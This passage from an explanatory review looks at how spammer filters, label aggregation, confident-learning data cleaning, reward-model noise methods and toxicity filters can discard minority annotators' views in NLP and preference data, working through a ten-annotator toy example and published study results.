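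As the filters removed more people, the remaining answers became more uniform. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the answers are spread evenly over the options. Random removal left the items' average entropy roughly unchanged. MACE and kappa lowered it, and CrowdTruth lowered it fastest, although its designers meant it to preserve ambiguity. CrowdTruth also reduced the standard deviation of the answers in both datasets, while MACE and kappa did so only on the survey.

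Removing people who click at random should make answers more uniform, so lower entropy isn't always a loss. A better test is whether the remaining answers still match those of the non-spammers. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer of the people the filter kept with the average answer of all non-spammers. On the survey, the gap between the two averages hardly changed while a filter removed fewer than 5% of people, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. With enough removal, every method moved the average away from that of the non-spammers.

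The paper shows that the filters tend to remove people whose answers are unusual. It doesn't report which honest annotators they removed, so it doesn't show that they excluded the views of a particular social group. A separate check would be needed to find out whether people with unusual answers share a perspective, as the members of G do.

The original screening of DICES-350 suggests how unevenly removal can affect different groups. Aroyo and colleagues' figures imply that they removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. They removed none of the 22 Latine raters and between 17% and 21% of each other racial group. The removed raters may simply have rushed, but Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from errors.

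### Why the filters miss spammers

Many filters assume a spammer's answers are erratic. Fleisig and colleagues found that most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers had unusually low entropy. Honest people's answers varied more, since they were responding to the items.

This finding partly follows from how Aroyo and colleagues identified spammers in DICES-350. One of their reasons for removing annotators was that they gave every conversation the same label, so some of the known spammers were bound to have low entropy. The survey is a fairer test because Huang and colleagues identified spam from written answers, which the filters don't use. They noted that these answers exposed spammers who might have gone unnoticed in a rating task. The evidence that many spammers look ordinary is stronger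 than the evidence that detectable ones are repetitive, because low-entropy spammers are easiest to see on DICES-350.

Fleisig and colleagues also replaced the real spammers with invented ones to separate the two kinds of behaviour. Some answered at random, and all three methods detected them well. Others always gave the most common answer in the dataset, like the eleventh annotator above. MACE found all of these on DICES-350, but CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody, and all three methods failed on the survey.

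MACE failed on the survey because the same answer was the most common one for most questions. Someone who always gave that answer nearly always matched the label MACE inferred, and so looked perfectly competent, while honest people who sometimes answered differently looked worse. The same would happen in the worked example without the ten comments that everyone finds toxic. The seven annotators in the majority would then label every comment "not toxic", as the spammer does, and MACE could not distinguish them from the spammer.

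Kappa's failure is more surprising, since it gave the eleventh annotator a score of 0. Fleisig and colleagues' explanation is that someone who always picks the most popular answer on a subjective task agrees with other people fairly often. Just over 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 were "safe", so a rater who always clicked "safe" would match the others about 60% of the time. The number of spammers may also contribute. Two people who always answer "not toxic" agree perfectly and would also agree perfectly by chance, so the formula for their kappa divides zero by zero. If the software counts that as full agreement, the spammers raise one another's scores. In the worked example, six such spammers would be enough to outrank G.

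Hovy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013. In their simulations, both MACE and majority vote worked better with annotators who guessed at random than with annotators who always chose the first label.

Fleisig and colleagues also recommend using other evidence, such as the time annotators spend, their record on earlier tasks, and test questions with known answers. Huang and colleagues' survey suggests some caution about judging work by time. When a task sets a minimum time, 41.5% of the workers said they do other things until it has passed, so a long time may not mean careful work. Workers may also be fast because they are experienced, and 22.4% said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

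### Missing spammers

Two datasets are a weak basis for general advice. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22, but they needed datasets that included both several people's answers to the same items and the answers of known spammers. Most failed the second requirement. Some had never recorded who the spammers were. For others, the creators had identified spammers but the data no longer existed, or they had described the removals without releasing the removed answers. Three had excluded only one annotator each, which is too few to study. Another covered spam tasks rather than spam workers. The word-sense, sentence and event-order data that Hovy and colleagues used to test MACE are also no longer available.

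Once a team has deleted the rejected answers, nobody else can check whether they came from spammers or dissenters. Published papers often leave out the details that would help. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers gave the number of labelled items for 86% of the tasks but released the guidelines for only 34% and described the annotators' training for 19%. The study also reports that papers often omit agreement figures and how the team settled disagreements. These gaps leave readers unable to tell whether anyone was filtered out for disagreeing, though they don't mean that a team did anything wrong.

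### Allowing each group its own answer

One remedy is to drop the assumption that every item has a single true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each group of annotators has its own true label for each item. In this model, annotators who make an effort give their group's label, and the software estimates each annotator's competence against that label. If the software were given a list of G's members in the worked example, it could rate all three as fully competent and still identify the spammer.

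Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, who gave five answers to each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed on more items, MACE, majority vote and three similar methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues point out that a team using the older methods might mistake good annotators who disagreed for bad ones.

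The simulation favours NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group shares the same view, as the model assumes. In real groups, someone who disagrees with their own group would still look like a spammer. NUTMEG also needs many answers per item when a group is small. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five answers per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels, but at 10%, even 15 were too few. On real data, NUTMEG's labels helped a model predict each group's judgements of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

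The method also requires each annotator's group membership, which annotators may not report truthfully. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of the workers said that questions about age cause them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Ivey and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that groups found by clustering, as in Vitsakis and colleagues' work, could replace demographic labels.

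### What the vote does to the answers that remain

Annotators who pass the filter can still be outvoted when their labels are combined with others'. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) measured how combining labels affects two sexism datasets. One, which they call GE, contains tweets that five people each labelled as sexist or not. The other, EDOS, contains posts from Gab and Reddit. Three annotators labelled each post, choosing among eleven classes of sexism if they found it sexist, and an expert settled disagreements.

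The researchers compared majority vote with the expert's decisions and with what they call minority vote, the label that the fewest annotators chose for each post. If everyone agrees, the two labels are the same. They focused on five EDOS classes that annotators easily overlook and that are often more harmful than casual insults.

| Class | Majority vote (%) | Expert (%) | Minority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
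| Threats of harm | 0.92 | 1.75 | 2.45 |
| Dehumanisation and sexual objectification | 6.54 | 5.69 | 10.33 |
| Backhanded compliments | 0.71 | 1.35 | 3.41 |
| Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 0.92 | 1.15 | 4.59 |
| Support for mistreating individual women | 1.79 | 2.08 | 5.36 |
| All five | 10.88 | 12.02 | 26.13 |

These classes therefore get less than half as many labels under majority vote as under minority vote. Pandya and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the form lets annotators choose only one class. When a post is dehumanising and also contains a slur, most annotators choose the obvious class and outvote anyone who notices the less obvious meaning.

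Minority vote includes annotators' mistakes as well as their insights. With three annotators and eleven classes, one careless click is enough to give a post a rare label, so the 26.13% is not an estimate of how common these classes really are. The gap is also smaller in the paper's breakdown of its test data, where condescending explanations make up 3.28% of labels under majority vote and 4.11% under minority vote.

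Labelling the GE tweets by minority vote instead of majority vote reverses the label on 34% of posts, but raises the share labelled sexist only from 31.46% to 34.32%. About 18% of posts must therefore change from "not sexist" to "sexist", and about 16% must change the other way. The outvoted annotators were less sensitive to sexism than the majority almost as often as they were more sensitive.

Pandya and colleagues then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels. On GE, the choice of voting rule affected the models' predictions much more than the labels, which differed by 2.86 percentage points. BERT classified 31.46% of posts as sexist when trained on majority labels and 43.37% when trained on minority labels. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28.29% and 48.57%. The models trained on minority labels also classified far more posts as sexist than the minority vote had,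 so these results do not show that the models learned the minority's view accurately.

On EDOS the pattern was less clear, but some of the rarest classes nearly vanished from the models' predictions. Both models trained on majority labels predicted condescending explanations for only 0.15% of posts, while RoBERTa trained on minority labels predicted them for 2.45%. A class with few examples is hard to learn, so even a modest loss of labels can mean that a model almost never predicts it.

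To estimate how many minority answers were mistakes, the researchers sampled 100 disagreements from each dataset. An expert counted a minority answer as valid if it had a reasonable justification, and as noise if it seemed arbitrary. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements in GE and 76% in EDOS to be valid. The language model GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert 87% of the time, although the prompt asked for an explanation only when the answer was valid. The expert's standard is also generous, because a reader who looks for a justification can often find one.

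A valid answer does not necessarily reflect a minority perspective, and Pandya and colleagues made no claims about the annotators who gave these answers. In GE, many valid disagreements do suggest different outlooks, for example on whether comparing women to delicate flowers is sexist. In EDOS, most arose because annotators had to choose one class for a post that fitted several. Letting them select several classes would have preserved those answers.

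## Can data cleaning tell a dissenting answer from a mistake?

Annotator filtering removes people, but many teams clean a dataset one label at a time. They train a model on the labels, then correct or delete those to which the model assigns a low probability. Nobody loses all their answers this way, but the method can still remove dissent along with mistakes, because a member of G who recognises a coded insult and a tired annotator who clicks "toxic" by accident leave the same entry in the data. Plank reserves the word "error" for differences with causes such as lapses of attention, and describes telling errors from real variation as an important challenge that researchers have largely overlooked.

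### Confident learning

Cleanlab is an open-source tool for finding wrong labels. It uses confident learning, a four-step method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019).

1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one of them, and have it predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction. These predictions are called out-of-sample probabilities. The model never saw the label it is being compared with, so it cannot have memorised it.
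2. Calculate a threshold for each class. The threshold for "toxic" is the average probability of "toxic" that the model gives to examples labelled "toxic".
3. Find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If the most probable of these differs from the example's label, flag the label.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train a new model on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many examples.

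Some earlier work used a simpler rule that flags every label that differs from the model's top prediction. Northcutt and colleagues added thresholds because models are often more confident about some classes than others. If a model tends to give "not toxic" a high probability, the threshold for "not toxic" is also higher.

The method takes one label per example, so each of the 1,000 answers in the worked example has to count as a separate example. Suppose an ideal model predicts exactly what share of the ten annotators gave each label.

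| Comments | "Toxic" answers | "Not toxic" answers | Predicted probability of "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that everyone finds toxic | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 that nobody finds toxic | 0 | 700 | 1 |
| 20 contested | 60 | 140 | 0.7 |

The simple rule flags all 60 of G's dissenting answers and nothing else, because the model thinks "not toxic" is likelier on every contested comment. Confident learning gives a different result. Its threshold for "not toxic" is the average over the 840 answers with that label:

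(700 × 1 + 140 × 0.7) / 840 = 0.95

On the contested comments, the model's probability reaches only 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the method keeps G's answers. If one of the seven accidentally clicks "toxic" on a harmless comment, the method would still catch the mistake, because a good model gives "not toxic" a probability close to 1, which is above the threshold.

This protection depends on the model being able to distinguish contested comments from harmless ones. Suppose it can't separate the 20 contested comments from the 70 harmless ones, perhaps because it has never learned the coded phrase that G objects to. Its best prediction is then the same probability of "not toxic" for all 90, which is 840/900, or 0.93. The threshold is also 0.93, so the method flags all 60 of G's answers. Real predictions would vary around the average, so it would flag only some of them. Confident learning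 is therefore more likely to flag answers from a perspective that the model has learned little about.

Northcutt and colleagues also assume that every example has one true label, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. That is reasonable for pictures of animals, where an annotator may well mistake a leopard for a jaguar but not for a bathtub. The assumption doesn't fit G, whose members call 20 particular comments toxic and never object to the other 70. The method also ignores who gave each label, so it cannot be used to detect that the same three people gave all 60.

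Flagged labels can be deleted automatically or checked by a person. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats them as candidates for human review. Unlike automatic deletion, review gives someone a chance to recognise G's point, although a reviewer who shares the majority's view would probably confirm the "error".

### When nearly half of the answers look wrong

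Data cleaning also affects chatbots, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's replies, and their judgements are called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five preference datasets and used the share of flagged answers as an estimate of the noise.

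| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The last figure, taken literally, means that the labels in SHP are barely better than coin tosses, but it may instead show that the model could not predict people's answers. If a model has learned nothing, its predictions scatter around 50% whatever the label. Both thresholds are then about 0.5, and confident learning flags about half of the data, so a figure close to 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are wrong.

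The kind of judgement may also matter. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two replies people preferred, while the other three datasets contain separate ratings for each reply. A good reply can lose to a slightly better one, and a model given one reply at a time is unlikely to predict that.

### SelectiveRM

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, ignores some of the answers while it trains a reward model. It builds on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of things at the lowest total cost. One set contains people's answers and the other contains the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching answer *i* to prediction *j* is

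cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The first part measures how different the two texts are by comparing the lists of numbers (zᵢ and zⱼ) that represent them in a language model. The second part measures how far the person's answer, rᵢ, is from the prediction, r̂ⱼ. An answer matches closely if the model predicts a similar answer for a similar text.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every answer. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which only has to match a fixed share, called the quota. It leaves out the answers that match worst, so they don't influence that round of training. Pan and colleagues describe them as answers that contradict the consensus among similar texts. They set the quota at 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, so on HH-RLHF the method would ignore about 39% of the answers in each round.

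In the worked example, suppose the reward model currently predicts the majority's answer on every comment. Its predictions match all 700 answers from the other seven annotators and G's answers on the 80 uncontested comments, but not G's 60 dissenting answers. If Cleanlab flagged those 60, its noise estimate is 6%, so the quota of answers to keep is 94%. SelectiveRM then drops exactly those 60, because they are the only answers that disagree with the consensus. If Cleanlab flagged nothing, the quota is 100% and G's answers stay.

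Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three of the five datasets, leaving out the two with high noise estimates. They treated the original labels as correct and flipped 20% of them in the main experiment. SelectiveRM cut the squared error of the reward model's predictions by about a quarter on HelpSteer (0.083 to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.089 to 0.057). It beat every competing method on that measure.

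These results show that the method handles artificial errors well. The experiments created those errors by flipping labels, so they cannot show how the method treats answers that annotators sincerely believe. The paper does not examine who gave the flagged answers in HH-RLHF or SHP, or whether the same people gave many of them. It lists "subjective bias" among the causes of noise, alongside fatigue and inattention. In its limitations section, the paper acknowledges that the method could fail if the noise follows a systematic pattern, but it presents this as a problem with adversaries, even though a sincere minority's answers would also be systematic.

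### CleanRM

A later method keeps every answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from a small set of trusted answers, which a developer might get from experts or by asking several people. They use it to estimate two error rates for each text: μ, the chance that a true "yes" was recorded as "no", and ν, the chance that a true "no" was recorded as "yes". If *r* is the recorded answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), the corrected answer is

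(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The method chooses error rates that make the corrected answers resemble the trusted ones on similar texts. It then uses those rates to adjust training, so that on average the reward model learns what it would have learned from correct labels.

CleanRM beat SelectiveRM on all three datasets, again with artificial errors. On HelpSteer, its predictions explained 34% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 29% for SelectiveRM. Here some texts were more likely than others to have their labels flipped, which is more realistic than flipping labels at the same rate for every text.

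But keeping an answer does not guarantee that it has any influence. If three annotators call a comment toxic and seven call it not toxic, the result depends on who supplied the trusted answers.

| Source of the trusted answers | Error rates | Corrected "toxic" answer | Corrected "not toxic" answer | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other seven | μ = 0, ν = 0.3 | 1 | −0.43 | 0 |
| G | μ = 0.7, ν = 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 1 |

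If the trusted answers come from the majority, the correction cancels G's dissent completely, but if they come from G, the model learns from the same ten answers that the comment is toxic. A developer could therefore use CleanRM to erase a perspective or amplify it by choosing whose answers to trust, and few people will ever look at that small set of labels.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily a difference in values can be treated as noise. A user receives two reasonable replies, one practical and one sympathetic. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that "neither criterion is universally dominant", but they suppose that the "true preference" is for the practical reply. The answers of people who value sympathy therefore count as departures from the true preference.

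### Answers that are not opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in preference data do not express a view at all. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly random answers. People without a view still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. If this is common in preference data, giving more weight to unusual answers could amplify noise instead of minority views.

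"Finding minority perspectives in annotation data" draws partly on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. It reports 44 cases where one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and sorts these cases into four types.

| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
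| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task failed | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

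Someone who rates the same greeting both 10 and 100 is probably not applying a principle. But the researchers assigned the types themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They also looked only at inconsistent answers, so the table does not show how common non-attitudes are.

Their broader estimate is that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (20%) received inconsistent scores from the same person. The prompts were identical in 135 of those pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. Where the replies differed, some of the differences in score may have been justified.

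In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. It contains few close matches, but three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words. About 17% of the time, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

### Testing for consistency

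Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an answer reflects a stable view.

- **Time:** does the person give the same answer to the same item later?
- **Wording:** does the answer survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- **Order:** when comparing two replies, does the person choose the same one if they swap places?
- **Related items:** do the person's answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

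For yes-or-no answers, the score on the first three tests is the share of repeated items on which the two answers match. On a 100-point scale, the researchers count answers within 15 points of each other as a match.

These tests compare each person's answers with their own other answers, so a member of G who consistently recognises a coded insult gets a perfect score. That is a great advantage over every method that measures disagreement with others. But a spammer who always clicks "not toxic" is also perfectly consistent. So is someone who misunderstands the question in the same way throughout, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass while answering different questions. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to each item.

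The scores also need adjusting for chance. The researchers suggest that a score of about 0.5 is a sign of non-attitudes. That holds for someone who answers by tossing a coin, but someone who calls a random 10% of comments toxic in each round will repeat their own answer 82% of the time.

The basic version, which only repeats items, is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators give 10,000 answers in total at $0.50 each, so repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Adding reworded items raises the cost by an estimated 15–25%, and a full study with interviews by 50% or more. The advice suits people who label thousands of items. In the offensiveness data that Fleisig and colleagues used for *When the Majority is Wrong*, each person rated about 20 comments,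 so 15–20 repeats would nearly double the work.

Random repeats are also inefficient for studying dissent. If a team picked 20 comments at random from the 100 in the worked example, only about four would be contested. The team could instead show annotators the comments on which they had disagreed with the majority. If an annotator's dissenting answers were slips that happen one time in ten, the chance of repeating them on all four chosen comments would be one in 10,000.

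### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. If those annotators were answering at random, many existing labels are wrong and filtering would improve them.

But the filter did not use repeated or reworded items. The researchers had language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they then calculated

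inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random group of that person's ratings

A low ratio means that someone gives similar ratings to the prompts in a theme, which could reflect a stable view. A high ratio could too, since a careful person may find some questions about privacy dangerous and others harmless.

In the worked example, whom the filter removes depends on how the comments are grouped into themes. If one theme consists of the 30 comments that G finds toxic, G's ratio is 0 because G's ratings don't vary within it. The other seven annotators call 10 of those comments toxic and 20 not toxic, so their ratio is about 2.5 and the filter would remove them, the majority. If the theme instead combines the 20 contested comments with 20 harmless ones, G's ratio is about 1.2 and the others' is 0, so the filter would remove G, even though nobody's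 answers have changed.

The annotators whom the filter removed also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that the filter removes people with a permissive outlook, who draw finer distinctions within a theme. The ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations, but repeating some items could.

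The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers simulated votes by five annotators at a time. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so keeping only the more consistent half would change about 11% of verdicts. The published figure appears to add the two counts together. The paper doesn't compare these results with halves chosen at random, which would also change some verdicts.

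Race, gender, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent 97 annotators were. The filter is therefore less likely to exclude mainly one demographic group, although it clearly favours one view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from variation by asking the annotators. Four people judged 500 sentence pairs, deciding whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. They could choose more than one label and had to write a one-sentence reason for each.

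At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, with names removed. They said whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it.

For one pair of sentences about Jesuit missionaries in Asia, an annotator chose "true" on the grounds that the speaker does not understand, which has nothing to do with missionaries. All four people rejected this reason, including the annotator who gave it, so there is enough information to identify the answer as a mistake.

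The researchers compared this standard with a stricter one, under which at least two of the other three annotators had to accept the reason.

| | Reasons kept | Labels per pair of sentences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the others | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Annotators withdrew about 11% of their own reasons, so some of the original disagreement was error, but much of it remained. Review by the other annotators removed more reasons and made the data more consistent, but it also overruled people who stood by their answers. For the label "leaves it open", the other annotators rejected 92 reasons that the people who wrote them still accepted. A team that judged data quality by agreement would prefer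 the stricter standard of review by others, and would lose those 92 reasons.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors that annotators had admitted in their own labels. Existing error-detection methods did much worse than people, and even GPT-4, the best system, did not match human performance. The study did not test confident learning, but its results are a reason not to treat any automatic flag as proof of a mistake.

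The study was small, its annotators were master's students and one of the researchers, and the task concerned logic more than values. A lone dissenter may also give up a sound view after reading three reasons against it. But if a member of G writes that a phrase is a coded insult, the others may realise what they missed, which they could not have learned from the label alone.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to show that a second round of judgements lets a statistical model estimate separately how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ. With only one round, the model can't separate these two effects.

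### Which tests separate dissent from error?

The methods would treat three kinds of answer in the worked example differently.

| Method | G's dissenting answers | An accidental click | Someone who always answers "not toxic" | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag whatever the model finds less likely | Flags all 60 | Usually flags it | Flags only the ten clearly toxic comments | One label per item |
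| Confident learning | Spares them if the model knows which comments are contested | Flags it if the comment is clear-cut | Flags only the ten clearly toxic comments | One label per item |
| Repeat items | Keeps them | Catches it if that item is repeated | Misses the person | Two answers from the same person |
| Ask for reasons and review them later | Keeps them if their authors still agree | Catches it | Probably exposes the person, who has no real reasons to give | A written reason for every answer and a second round |

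Repeating items and reviewing reasons are the best tests, because they show whether people stand by their own answers. Neither is enough alone. Repeats also need questions with obvious answers, to catch people who always click the same option. Collecting and reviewing reasons is slow. In *VariErr NLI*, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. A practical compromise would be to repeat a sample of the questions on which people dissented, and ask for reasons only when they give the same answer again. The expert who judged 69% of the minority answers valid in Pandya and colleagues' tweets had to guess the annotators' reasons afterwards.

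Confident learning is still useful for deciding which labels to check first. But when each item has only one label and no record of who gave it, modelling cannot show whether an unusual answer was sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same reply twice. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 answers in HH-RLHF, but the evidence needed to tell dissent from error in them was probably never collected.

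## How do toxicity filters remove minority voices?

A team can train a classifier on its annotators' merged answers and run it over billions of sentences that no annotator has read. Language models first learn from huge collections of web text, a stage called pretraining. Many developers clean the collection beforehand with a toxicity filter, which removes text judged offensive or harmful. The filter can be a classifier or a list of banned words.

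Filters that use a classifier remove text by or about minority groups partly because of whose answers decided the training labels. Annotators who don't know a dialect, or who know little about a group, label its text toxic. The classifier learns to associate the dialect or the group's name with toxicity, and the filter then deletes other text with the same features, whatever it means.

In the worked example, G objected to comments that the others found harmless. Minority annotators often disagree in the opposite direction. For example, speakers of a dialect may find a phrase harmless that outsiders find offensive. Suppose a quarter of annotators know that a phrase is friendly and the rest think it is abusive. If three randomly chosen annotators label a comment containing it, there is an 84% chance that the majority will call it toxic.

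### From labels to a biased classifier

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Tweets with a higher estimate were more likely to have been labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The link with hate labels was much weaker, with a slightly negative correlation for "hate speech" in the smaller collection and a correlation of 0.14 for "hateful" in the larger one.

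The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared each classifier's mistakes on the two dialects. White-aligned English here means text that the software associates with white Americans.

| Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: classified as offensive, but annotators disagreed | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: classified as abusive, but annotators disagreed | 26.0% | 4.5% |
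| Smaller collection: classified as harmless, but annotators disagreed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: classified as harmless, but annotators disagreed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

A filter built on the first classifier would delete nearly half of the African American English tweets that the annotators did not find offensive. The share of harmless tweets deleted could be even higher, because the test treats the annotators' labels as correct. If they marked a friendly tweet as offensive, the test counts the classifier as correct when it flags that tweet too.

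The dialect software might have distorted these results, but the pattern also appeared in tweets by people who had stated their race. The first classifier labelled tweets by African Americans offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each group's norms.

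Sap and colleagues also tested whether missing context was part of the cause. Workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five answers per tweet in each condition. When workers saw only the text, in 42.5% of their answers they judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers identified as white. Context changed the labels, but the experiment can't establish which labels are right. The researchers note that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

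### The C4 word list

A word list needs no annotators, but it can remove the same kinds of text because it doesn't account for who is speaking or what they mean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a widely used collection of web pages. C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word from a list originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

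The word list deleted 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. Of 100,000 deleted pages sorted by topic, only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and some were about same-sex marriage, so most of the sample was material the list was meant to catch. A word list also cannot distinguish hostile slurs from reclaimed ones, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility.

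The 42% figure is uncertain because it depends on the same dialect software that Sap and colleagues used. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to read texts from C4 that the software had classed as African American. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the software gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the pages behind the 42% figure were therefore probably not in the dialect.

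The main conclusion still holds, because a second tool supports it. This tool detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and Deas and colleagues found that every feature became rarer after the word list was applied. But the software classed only 0.11% of pages as African American English before the deletions and 0.07% afterwards, so dropping the word list would still leave very little of the dialect. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

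They also found that the word list removed some text that native speakers thought stereotyped them or was unsuitable for a model to produce. But the speakers agreed so little about which texts these were (kappa was −0.02 for stereotypes and 0.19 for suitability) that it is hard to say how much of the removal was beneficial.

### Detoxifying a trained model

Developers can also try to reduce toxicity after pretraining. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four methods on GPT-2, an early language model. The first continued its training on comments labelled not toxic, which works much like a filter. Two others steered the model's output, one with a classifier and one with a second language model. The fourth generated ten replies and kept the least toxic.

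The researchers measured the side effects with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Some of the rise probably occurred because the researchers trained the methods on comments and tested them on tweets, but that doesn't explain why perplexity rose more on the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

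Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and white-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. At the strongest setting of one detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations of tweets with the original model's. The detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when a tweet was in African American English.

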